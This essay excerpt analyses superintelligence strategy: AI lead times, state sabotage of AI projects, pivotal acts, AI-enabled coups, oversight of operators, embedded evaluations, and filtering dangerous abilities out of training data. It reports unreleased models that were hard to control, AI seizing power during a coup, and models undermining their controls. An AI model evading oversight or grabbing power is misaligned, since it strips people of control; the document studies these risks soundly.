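### How long AI leads last

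Nobody can measure *L* for a superintelligence that does not exist, but current models give some idea of how quickly rivals catch up. Most studies compare closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, with *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. The best open-weight models are now mostly Chinese.

Since January 2026, Epoch AI has found the leading open-weight models an average of four months behind on its overall index of ability. The gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and puts the gap at four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten on private ones. The private results are probably the better guide, because developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not.

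Hacking ability is a more direct test, because it bears on power over other people and some developers restrict access to their best models because of it. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that leading open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released in most of 2025. On short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, matched closed models from February. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model from November 2025.

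At that point it was unclear whether open models could match the large jump that closed models had made in April. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 32.2 per cent in tests where the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent. But in August the Chinese laboratory Z.ai judged its new GLM-5.3 so capable at hacking that it delayed releasing the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

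By December an open-weight model had reached the level of a model whose developer restricts access. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the two did about equally well on three new simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, four months after Anthropic released Mythos 5, and published the weights in November. Anthropic limits access to Mythos so that it can block dangerous requests. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, notes that Moonshot can't restrict the use of its model in the same way. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42.

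These lags fall near the short end of Yudkowsky's range. If they held for a superintelligence, its operators would have roughly half a year to turn its output into decisive power. They might have more time, because the comparisons use release dates and a laboratory may have much stronger models that it has not released. Rivals also catch up partly by training their own models on the answers of public ones, which they could not do with a secret task AI.

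Theft could shorten a rival's lag almost to nothing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which only the highest level would stop a state's best-funded operations. AI companies generally reach level two or three. A state that stole the operators' model would have a comparable AI as soon as it could run the copy.

But running a stolen model takes chips, where the gap between the United States and China is much wider. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* put Huawei's Horinger site at 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI estimates that the world's largest data centre had about that capacity in August 2024, so Horinger reached that scale two years later.

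Of the AI computing power that companies have installed since 2022, about 72 per cent is in the United States and 10 per cent in China. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Based on the installed shares, a Chinese rival with a stolen superintelligence might run one copy for every seven the Americans could run. That could be enough for a bounded task such as designing a defence, but not for a contest that depends on how many copies each side is running.

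### Why a few months might still be enough

In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that in a rapid intelligence explosion "it's plausible a lead of mere months could be decisive". In such an explosion, AI improves AI, and the improved AI does so faster still. A rival a few months behind could then have a system of roughly human ability while the leader has one well beyond it.

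Hendrycks and colleagues consider AI systems that do research and make AI development ten times faster. Suppose the leader reaches this stage four to seven months before its rival, the same lag as today. By the time the rival gets there, the leader has made 40 to 70 months of progress at the old pace, so the gap in ability is far larger than it is now.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give reasons to doubt that the gap would grow so wide. Extra computing power and data may bring smaller and smaller gains, which would make it harder to push ahead than to catch up. Better algorithms could offset this, but nobody knows whether their gains would shrink too. They also argue that very fast progress increases the risk that people lose control of the AI, in which case no operator would hold the advantage. Katzke and Futerman likewise argue that control is most likely to fail during the sudden leap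 that a decisive advantage requires.

Speeding up research would not speed up a factory by the same factor. Aschenbrenner's examples seem to allow for this. He imagines robot factories producing thousands of interceptors for each nuclear missile, and he expects superintelligence to leave other militaries "hopelessly outclassed" within "a matter of years". These two claims are consistent if the lead keeps growing while the factories are built. The rival would then have years to see what was happening, so the outcome would depend less on *L* than on *D*.

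### Sabotage before the work is finished

Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals would use that time. They argue that no major power would wait for another to gain a monopoly. If the other state kept control of its AI, it could dictate terms to everyone, and if it lost control, the AI would threaten everyone. Either way, rivals would have a reason to disable the project. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes relations between the AI superpowers.

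They describe a series of possible, escalating attacks. A state might begin with espionage, then secretly corrupt a training run or make chips fail more often. If that did not work, it could openly attack a data centre's power or cooling, fire missiles at it, or threaten targets unrelated to AI. A project could try to hide underground, but construction would take three to five times as long, the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars, and an insider or a hacker could still compromise it.

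A task AI's limits would give it no special protection from rivals. A rival observing a data centre from outside can't tell whether the AI will carry out bounded tasks or pursue broader aims, and has good reason to fear either. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that inspections could help distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary ones. But even if an inspector confirmed that the AI stayed within its tasks, its operators could still choose harmful ones.

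The historical evidence for sabotage is mixed. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Nobody carried out either attack, and both countries built nuclear weapons. States do sometimes sabotage a rival's project, as with Stuxnet, but that attack damaged Iran's nuclear programme without ending it.

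Katzke and Futerman also expect rivals to consider a limited attack. Rivals would have to attack before the superintelligence was ready, since an AI they could still deter afterwards would not have given its owner a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman see three ways a state might race without a serious risk of war: its rivals might not understand the stakes, it might keep the project secret, or its rivals might expect to win the race themselves. They think secrecy is probably impossible for a project of the necessary size. Rivals also become more likely to understand the stakes as people publicize the decisive power of superintelligence.

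Sabotage therefore mainly threatens large, slow, visible projects. It could stop operators from training their AI, or from building a missile defence afterwards, but it would do little against operators who already had the AI and needed only two weeks.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the standoff would be stable even against large projects. If AI helped developers find and fix the flaws in their own security, rivals might have only missiles left to threaten them with, and a false report about one data centre could start a nuclear crisis. For the standoff to hold, each side would also have to believe the other was ready to attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect deterrence to delay powerful AI but not prevent it, because better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers do without enormous data centres. A rival would then have to find and disable many ordinary-looking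 buildings, and might not know about all of them.

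## The objection that no operator should hold this choice

A rival state can threaten to sabotage a superintelligence that it fears, but most people can't, so they would have to rely on the restraint of whoever gives it orders. Some critics therefore object to task AI even if the machine works perfectly. If a machine carries out any order, its safety depends on how wisely its operators use it, and making it more obedient increases their power without improving their judgment.

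Supporters of task AI concede part of this. Arbital says the obvious disadvantage of such a system is *moral hazard*, meaning that it may tempt its users to misuse it. Operators of a task AI face this temptation for as long as they use the system, whereas the makers of a sovereign face it mainly during development, when they could write their own wishes into its goals. The makers may have no special power over anyone at that stage, so other people could still stop them.

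The length of that period matters. Suppose the operators have a 2 per cent chance of giving in to temptation each year. The chance that they give in at some point within *n* years is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

which is about 6 per cent over three years and 33 per cent over twenty. The 2 per cent is only illustrative, and the real risk would change over time, since operators retire and their successors may have fewer scruples. Bensinger expects people to need decades of experience with working AGI before they can fully align one with human values. But he also thinks fast emulations of human researchers could get through the necessary reflection in a few calendar years, which would leave much less time for temptation.

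### Harm before the machine exists

The AI researcher Andrew Critch thinks the problem begins well before anyone has an obedient superintelligence. In a 2022 essay, he criticised people who want the first team with safe AGI to shut down all other AGI projects by force. He said force included hacking, tiny robots that destroy chips, mass propaganda and threats, even if nobody got hurt.

A team with this plan needs recruits who will accept a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. Critch predicted that other institutions would stop cooperating with the team, and that its members would trust each other less as it grew and people left. If the team did get a powerful machine, it would feel pressure to use it before competitors could intervene. Former employees would probably have revealed the plan by then, so competitors would have reason to fear for their property and even their lives.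 They would rush to finish first and take more risks.

Critch (2022) noted in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* that a chief executive who hires people willing to sabotage other companies for the greater good also has to worry that one of them might leave with the AI on a thumb drive. None of these harms requires malicious operators or an AI that disobeys them, and most could occur even if the team never built its AGI.

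Critch also found a gap in the argument for force. He accepted that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI. But it doesn't follow that the first team has to stop them itself. Before it has AGI, the team will probably develop other surprising abilities, which it can demonstrate to influential outsiders who had not believed in the danger. Those outsiders could then help regulate the technology. Critch even wanted humanity to have a way to destroy computer hardware in an emergency, but he objected to AGI developers planning it.

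### Sharing the work among many institutions

Critch's alternative is a *pivotal process*, in which many institutions together bring about a change as large as a pivotal act. He imagined, for example, an "AI immune system" in which computers across the internet would become much more secure and a network of devices would use electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that seemed to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed different parts.

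He argued that the shared version would be safer because the world would change piece by piece. He also thought it would be easier, because nobody would alarm everyone else by planning to change the world alone. He admitted that it would involve many difficult coordination problems, and he did not predict that humanity would solve them.

Yudkowsky replied by asking how the "world global dictatorship" running the devices would monitor every computer and what violence it would use against countries that refused. He said he talked about burning all GPUs to be frank about how frightening such plans are, and that Critch's plan might sound gentler only because it was vague. Another reader asked what the system would do if a rogue AI seemed to be in China or Russia and those countries had not joined.

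Critch asked readers to assume that his example would work so that he could discuss who should bring it about. The questions still weaken his argument, since a shared system also needs enforcement. Sharing helps if each participant keeps control of its own part and can refuse to take part in an abuse. If the network had a single command centre, one group would again operate it, however many countries had helped to build it.

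Other readers doubted that governments would act at all. One pointed to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. There is still no worldwide ban, despite frightening demonstrations and many proposed rules. This reader thought a team acting alone was far more likely to succeed, even allowing for the hostility it would provoke. Critch answered that the reader had left out the consequences of intending the act for years beforehand.

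A different reader asked what the team would do after melting the GPUs. Every government would treat the team as an enemy and rebuild the factories, so the team would need an AI that could defeat every army, and the team would probably have to govern. The first reader agreed that melting the GPUs would not be enough by itself. This concession is significant because acting alone looks much easier than persuading governments only if one ignores the years of enforcement afterwards.

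People also disagree more generally about where safety comes from. In the discussion under *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, one participant argued that people mostly don't make complex systems safer through heroic changes. A defender of pivotal acts replied that such general rules don't help people recognise an exception, and that AGI is unlike anything before it. The first participant answered that heroic firefighters might save a nuclear power plant in an emergency, but most of the plant's safety comes from layers of protection that stop one failure from causing another. This comparison favours layers as long as people can survive the occasional failure and repair the gap. If a single unsafe superintelligence could kill everyone, layers that stopped 99 out of 100 would not be enough.

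### A kind of world government

The sceptic who argued with Bensinger in 2022 was more worried about what would happen if the act succeeded. A handful of people would use an obedient AGI to stop everyone else from building an unsafe one. He expected this arrangement to be highly unstable, even if those people were the NSA or the UN Security Council. They could not rely on controlling GPUs forever, because people can compute with other hardware. They would also be strongly tempted to use the AGI for things unrelated to dangerous AI. He concluded that anyone in that position becomes a kind of world government.

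Bensinger thought people should face the moral hazards rather than "just give up and die", since he had heard no plausible plan that avoided having to deal somehow with the spread of AGI. He also pointed out that "safer" can mean either less likely to cause harm or less likely to be followed by harm. When US regulators blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they prevented harm the tests could have caused, but the lack of testing did much more harm. A developer who renounces pivotal acts may likewise become less dangerous without making the world safer.

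He also denied that whoever acts first must impose their own values. The operators could end the immediate danger and then debate with the rest of the world whether to attempt CEV and which version to use. He thought they would have little to gain by taking more than their share, because the universe has far more resources than people need. He shared the sceptic's pessimism about any group inclined to give in to temptation, and agreed that the situation would be fragile.

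Abundant resources would weaken greed as a motive, but people also want status, revenge or victory for their ideology, and two rivals can't both have the final say. The operators would also have to keep their promise to consult everyone even though nobody could force them to. Bensinger's reply describes how a good group might use such power, but not how anyone would make sure the group was good and stayed good.

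The operators' plan for the time they gain also matters. A participant in the discussion of pivotal acts observed that a six-year delay is enough only if someone has a plan that secures a good future in that time. Without such a plan, the operators would have to keep enforcing the ban, and the temptation would continue.

### Seizing power without helpers

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that advanced AI could allow a small group to seize control of a country. In the past, anyone attempting a coup needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers to hold the streets and officials to run the ministries. Coups have failed when enough of them refused. If AI systems could do this work and were loyal to the plotters, the plotters would no longer need anyone else's cooperation.

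A calculation shows how much protection this could remove. Suppose an illegal order needs 100 people to carry it out, and each has a 5 per cent chance of refusing in a way that stops it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody stops it is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. If AI does most of the work and the order needs only five people, the chance rises to 77 per cent. Real soldiers and officials influence each other, so the true figures would be different, but replacing people with obedient machines still leaves fewer people who might refuse.

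Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar described three ways this could happen. Leaders might openly replace their staff with AI that is loyal to them. Someone might secretly train an AI to serve them while it appeared to serve an institution. Or a few people might have exclusive access to abilities nobody else could match. A task AI is designed to do what its operators ask, so it resembles the openly loyal kind. With a secretly loyal AI, the official operators would not really be in control.

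A commenter on this work warned that a coup of this kind could also help the AI take power for itself. People who rely on AI to seize power have to trust it a great deal, and they can't easily use other people to control it. If it were less obedient than they believed, they would have removed most of the people who could have stopped it.

Exclusive access is the easiest of these dangers to see in 2026. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, a November Axios article based on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported that both companies hold models far more powerful than any they have released. Many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely, and people inside and outside the companies are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use.

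Anthropic had already described an unreleased model, "Model 2", in August. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company had no plans to release it but was using it heavily for coding, generating data and work by AI agents. The model was noticeably better at many internal tasks, though the improvement was smaller than the one from Anthropic's first Mythos model earlier in the year.

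Keeping a dangerous model inside a company protects the public from misuse by outsiders. But it also prevents outsiders from using the model to build defences, and leaves the choice of its tasks to the company alone. Mills mentions a compromise in which the companies would keep their strongest models and let outsiders benefit through products in fields such as science and mathematics. The companies would still decide which products to offer and what else to use the models for. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company is also responsible for how it uses models itself. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

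Mills's sources said, however, that these unreleased models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, so they are not obedient task AIs. A company can't count on such a model to carry out a coup, any more than it can count on one to copy a strawberry and stop. A few people already have exclusive access to much stronger AI, but this doesn't show that they can use it to gain decisive power. That danger would grow if the companies learned to control the models and still kept them to themselves.

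Mills's report also shows a protection that loyal AI would remove. She learned about the models because people who worked with them or knew about them, some of whom feared that executives would choose profits over safety, were willing to talk. If AI did the same research, far fewer people would be able to warn anyone.

### Limits on the people who give the orders

If the danger comes from operators, limiting the machine's behaviour is not enough. Somebody also has to limit what the operators can order, and those limits have to hold even when the operators want to escape them.

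A rule could require several independent parties to approve each task, as a bank may require two people to open a vault, so that a single dishonest operator could not act alone. The parties would have to be truly independent, since three directors offer little more protection than one if the same chief executive can dismiss them all. The parties would also need to understand what they were approving, which could be difficult if a superintelligence had devised the method.

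Approval also takes time. At two days per task, the operators would wait 200 days for approval of a hundred tasks, about as long as the lead over rivals that current models suggest. Bensinger already expected careful projects to be slower than careless ones and feared that any unnecessary step would widen the gap. The parties could approve tasks in batches, but would then examine each one less closely. The arrangements that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in autumn 2026 let outsiders examine and report, but not vote on what the companies ask their models to do.

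Approving tasks one at a time can also miss harm that builds up across several tasks. A map of a capital's telephone exchanges, a list of which officers command which barracks and a program that drafts letters in a minister's style might each have an innocent purpose, but someone who saw all three requests together would have reason to worry. Reviewers would therefore need a complete request log that the operators could not edit, and the authority to ask what the whole series was for.

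US law is moving towards some reporting on internal use, though not as far as this. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Mowshowitz describes the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress. It would establish a national version of the framework in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, including reports on incidents and on the risks of using models internally. Officials might learn from a risk report how dangerous a model is, but not necessarily what its owners had asked it to do.

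Developers could also train the machine to refuse orders that would help anyone seize power illegitimately, as a conscientious soldier would. In the constitution it released for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic instructs the model not to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic itself asks. Claude should consider whether people are gaining power by a fair process, remain accountable, and are acting openly.

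A machine that refuses such orders can still accept correction and shutdown, so refusing them need not make it dangerous in other ways. But it has to understand a good deal about law and politics to recognise an illegitimate order, and part of the appeal of a task AI was that it would need to know less about human values. The rule would also forbid some pivotal acts. A private team's secret order to melt every GPU in the world would fail all three of Anthropic's tests. The same order from many governments acting openly under a treaty might pass, so a machine with this rule would suit Critch's shared process better than a single team's plan.

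Operators who own the machine might get round the rule by retraining it or using a different model. Anthropic acknowledges in its constitution that some of its specialised models do not fully fit the document. Customers can also switch to another supplier. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over safety limits. Within hours, OpenAI agreed to supply its models for secret government networks. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's safety concerns, but critics think the terms still allow many military uses, such as spying on Americans.

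Outside inspectors could check whether operators were respecting all these limits. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that this is too late because some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally. These risks may also depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Testing just before release also misses models that the company never intends to release.

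In September 2026, leading AI companies promised outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the promise but warned that it might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on the companies' decisions. Anthropic announced in October that it had given such access to six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and compared them to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports.

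OpenAI followed in November with a more limited pilot. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, with access to agreed parts of the company's training, testing and internal use of models (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)). Apollo has secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's staff will spend six weeks on site, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

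In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors but concluded that the pilot did not provide the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised on 12 September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman had promised.

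Even with full access, inspectors who examined only the model could miss misuse by its owners. Apollo Research will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce will review how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating for reward. A perfectly obedient model could pass both examinations while its owners used it to prepare a coup. To guard against that, inspectors would need to read the owners' orders as well as study the model. They would also need access that the owners could not end while the model was in use.

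## Whether dangerous abilities can be left out of a capable system

Inspectors would have less to fear from an AI that lacked the skills a takeover requires. It might outdo every living engineer but be no better than an ordinary person at strategy, hacking and persuasion. If it strayed from its task, people would have a fair chance of noticing and stopping it, so it would be unlikely to gain decisive power for itself. Its operators could still ask it for a brain scanner or a missile defence and supply the strategy themselves. If anyone could build such an AI, it would be much easier to believe that bounded tasks can be both safe and decisive.

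### Red cars and blue cars

Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about this in 2021. Yudkowsky gave the example of a system trained to drive red cars. "When you optimize for red cars you get the blue car capability", he wrote. The patterns the system learns for steering and braking don't depend on a car's colour, so it will be able to drive blue cars even if it has never practised on one. Developers might train it to refuse to drive blue cars, but they can't leave out the ability simply by never training it on them.

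Yudkowsky thought engineering and manipulating people were more alike than they look, because solving any hard problem involves searching for actions that lead, through a complicated world, to a result that scores well. Designing a machine and getting somebody to unlock a door both fit that description. Humans have a part of the brain for vision but none for designing cars, so they design cars with abilities that evolved for other purposes, such as chipping handaxes and dealing with each other. He also pointed to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The economist Robin Hanson had expected AI to need separate training for each field, but GPT-3 was more general than even Yudkowsky had predicted.

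Ngo also took GPT-3 as evidence for his view. It could reason about many subjects but pursued very little, and it became incoherent when it ran for long. He thought developers might build systems that understood the world much better than people do but were much less "agentic", by which he roughly meant having large-scale goals and being able to pursue them for a long time. Humans evolved in places where they had to survive all day and gained from taking over the tribe, unlike a network trained to predict things or solve scientific problems. Evolution has done very little to optimise human brains for science, so Ngo expected an AI as good as Einstein at science to be considerably easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world.

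Yudkowsky accepted this in a broad sense, but replied that people who don't know what two skills have in common will overestimate how far one can develop without the other. Ngo answered that people also make the opposite mistake, lumping abilities together when they don't know how each one works. Yudkowsky agreed that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears would be too quick to assume that anything that can see can also hear.

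Ngo and Yudkowsky came closer to agreeing about systems that do only part of a scientist's job. Yudkowsky granted that an AI would be safer in an important way if it only analysed data from a particle collider that it had neither built nor run, because it would never have to design an experiment, which means looking for actions with particular effects. But he knew of no pivotal act that required only data analysis. Ngo also imagined an AI trained on experiments lasting hours or days, which would forget what it was doing if it ran for a month. Yudkowsky thought a limit on memory was a sensible precaution but not a reliable one. He recalled a language model that was trained on passages of about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) and could then handle passages of about 4,000.

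Others have disagreed about which abilities an AI would gain first. One forum commenter argued that humans evolved to resist deception but not to do mathematics, so an AI that improved evenly at everything would surpass them at mathematics long before it could fool them. Another replied that people fall for crude manipulation every day. A third expected that any AI able to design working nanotechnology would already be superhuman at hacking, which assumes it would learn both at about the same time.

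Developments since 2021 have weakened Ngo's case somewhat. He said he would be much less optimistic if models had to train to act in complex environments before they could learn to reason. GPT-3 needed no such training, but developers now use a lot of reinforcement learning to make their best models reason and act. His forgetful scientist is also less plausible as a commercial product, because an AI that can work for days, like the one that attacked HAWK, is more useful than one that can't. Even if developers can leave an ability out, it will stay out only as long as nobody has a strong reason to add it.

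### Designs that leave something out

Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes a task AI that isn't allowed to model minds in more detail than its designers have approved. An AI that can't predict its programmers will have trouble manipulating them. It is also less likely to redesign itself or create a simulated person detailed enough to suffer. It would still have to accept correction and carry out its tasks safely, but Arbital counts it among the few restricted designs that might be both safer to build and capable of a pivotal act.

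Deciding what counts as modelling a mind is difficult, because people have affected almost everything an engineer works with. The route of a road, for example, depends on where people wanted to go. In one version of the design, human monitors would approve each new subject the AI proposed to think about. If it proposed one every second, they would receive 86,400 requests a day. At one minute per request, reviewing them would take 180 people working eight-hour shifts.

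A behaviorist genie could plausibly give its operators decisive power. Arbital suggests that it might be able to invent and deploy nanotechnology. The operators in the emulation example had placed much the same restriction on their machine. In a conflict, the genie could not predict how a rival government would react, so its operators would have to. A commenter on the proposal doubted that anyone would give up so much ability for safety. They also thought that an AI that became dangerous as soon as it thought about people must have some deeper fault, which would probably cause trouble in another way.

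In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed dividing up an AI's work rather than its knowledge. In his model of comprehensive AI services, many systems each perform a task, such as translation or design, and one of the services is developing new services. Together they could do everything a superintelligence could, without any single agent pursuing goals of its own. A translation service may need to know about law, cookery and insults, but its task is still only to translate. Drexler's proposal therefore doesn't depend on Ngo's claim about red and blue cars, because the services could have every ability between them, provided that people chose the goals.

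Anyone with access to the full range of services could order superhuman engineering, planning and probably hacking. This could give the customer decisive power without giving any to the AI. Drexler acknowledges that services could empower bad actors and help somebody build a dangerous agent. He claims only that his model would make AI easier to control. How much power one customer could gain would depend on who owned the services. If several companies sold equally good services, a threatened rival could buy a defence.

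Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" in 2025 that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories that fit the available data. The other would answer questions by taking all those theories into account, each according to its probability:

P(answer) = sum over theories of P(theory given the data) × P(answer given the theory)

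Suppose one theory of how a drug works has a probability of 90 per cent and implies a 5 per cent chance of serious harm, while another has a probability of 10 per cent and implies an 80 per cent chance. Weighing both theories gives an estimated risk of 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 12.5 per cent. A system that used only the more probable theory would estimate 5 per cent. Bengio and his colleagues hoped that a system that weighs competing theories could speed up research and also serve as a guardrail, blocking another AI's proposed action if the probability of harm was too high.

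This is close to what Ngo had in mind, and Yudkowsky's reply to Ngo applies to it. He said every AI output affects the world, so calling a problem intellectual does not make it safe to have a powerful, misaligned mind solve it. Operators could also easily turn predictions into designs. They could have an ordinary program generate a million candidate weapons, ask the Scientist AI how likely each was to work, and build the one most likely to work. Together, the program and the Scientist AI would be searching for a result, as an agent does. If the predictions were good enough, this search could give the operators decisive power, and they would be the ones deciding whether to add it.

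The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, identifies three properties that are most dangerous in combination: autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would forbid systems that have all three at or above the level of the most capable people. Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future*, the chapter on what to build in their place, permits systems with two of the properties but warns that they will take major efforts to manage. Each pair could still be useful to somebody seeking power:

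| Properties present | Property missing | A possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and intelligence | Generality | Attacking computer networks |
| Generality and intelligence | Autonomy | Designing a missile defence for people to build |
| Autonomy and generality | Intelligence | Replacing the officials and soldiers who might refuse an order |

The first two uses could be decisive if the systems were superhuman. Besides separation, Aguirre would cap the computing power available to any AI, and he wants developers to estimate the probability that an autonomous system will exceed its limits and justify that estimate. He expects full AGI to "absorb and seek power rather than grant it". *Keep the Future Human* notes that companies and governments could still use the permitted tools to concentrate power, and suggests remedies such as public ownership and AI assistants with a legal duty to put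 their users first.

### Removing a subject from the training data

The most direct way to keep an ability out of a model is to remove the material that teaches it from the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Deep Ignorance* with biology that might help someone make a weapon. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on all the data and others on only the documents that contained fewer than two terms from a blocklist. The strictest filter removed 8.4 per cent of documents in the main stage of training. On a test that made models evaluate each possible answer separately, the filtered models did about as well as chance on questions related to dangerous biology. They showed no measurable loss of general ability.

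The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. Filtering remained effective for up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as treatments that suppress the material after a model has learned it. Models given those treatments could also recover the knowledge during further training on unrelated text, which the filtered models could not do because they had never learned it.

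In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed individual tokens from the training data rather than whole documents. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. It scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Filtering slightly lowered its biology scores but did not lower its scores on other subjects. Filtering had more effect on larger models, which is good evidence that models don't fill such gaps by themselves as they grow.

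That evidence covers only small models, the largest with 1.8 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend might reverse if very capable models could learn from a few passages the filter missed, or from examples supplied later. GPT-2 had earlier picked up basic French in a similar way, from stray phrases in the English documents it was trained on.

Specialised scientific models can separate abilities more completely. Protein language models learn only from the sequences of building blocks that make up proteins, so they can be very useful to biologists without being able to hack or persuade anyone. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two abilities could also be separated within such a model. The researchers trained some models without any viral proteins and compared how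 well models of different sizes ranked the effects of mutations, with a perfect ranking scoring 1.

| Protein type | Gain from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, unfiltered | The same gain, filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Viral | 0.196 | 0.071 |
| Non-viral | 0.232 | 0.231 |

These figures could support both Ngo and Yudkowsky. The filter removed most of the improvement on viral proteins and almost none of the improvement on other proteins. But the filtered models still achieved 36 per cent of the viral improvement without training on any viral proteins. The true share could be anywhere from 13 to 60 per cent, and some close relatives of viral proteins remained in the data.

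Restoring the largest model's lost ability to predict viral sequences took only $47 to $79 of computing, which is no obstacle to operators who own the model and have the missing data. Good data can cost much more. One public set of documents and test questions on several dangerous subjects cost over $200,000 to make. But operators seeking decisive power could easily afford that too, so filtering does little to limit their power. It might still stop an AI from gaining power for itself, as long as the AI can't retrain itself or look up what it has missed. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models answered questions about dangerous biology well when given the relevant passage, and an engineering AI with internet access could find such passages itself.

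Strategy and persuasion may also be much harder to filter out than virology. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) concludes that filtering gives lasting protection when it removes an entire field of science or engineering, but not when it targets a narrow topic or a tendency such as toxicity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds that filtering works better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that scientific facts are precise and appear in only a few documents, while a tendency doesn't depend on any particular fact. Virology has its own journals and vocabulary, but people deceive, bargain and scheme in novels, histories and office emails, so filtering out all of this would remove much of human writing. Hacking falls in between, because documents about it are easy to recognise, but it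 depends heavily on understanding how software works, which an engineering AI would also need.

### Abilities that spread

Most developers of general models are not trying to keep abilities apart, and some dangerous ones seem to have appeared as a by-product. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks, and its hacking skills came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. AISI found that Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when told to do so, whereas two years earlier the best models could barely complete beginners' exercises. The blog post *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) argues instead that the improvement probably came from serious reinforcement learning aimed at these skills, which would mean they were not a by-product. Outsiders can't see the training data, so they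 can't be sure which account is right.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that a single model scored 98 per cent on a test of very hard mathematics, 99.9 per cent on a set of unfamiliar games and 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a hacking test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model worked out the games' rules, invented a compact notation for them and built its own tools. At launch, OpenAI had Astra refuse to write working attacks on software, and planned to loosen this restriction within weeks for some defenders. Astra therefore has the ability to write such attacks but usually declines to use it. This protects the public only as long as the model keeps refusing, and it doesn't restrict OpenAI, which can change what the model refuses.

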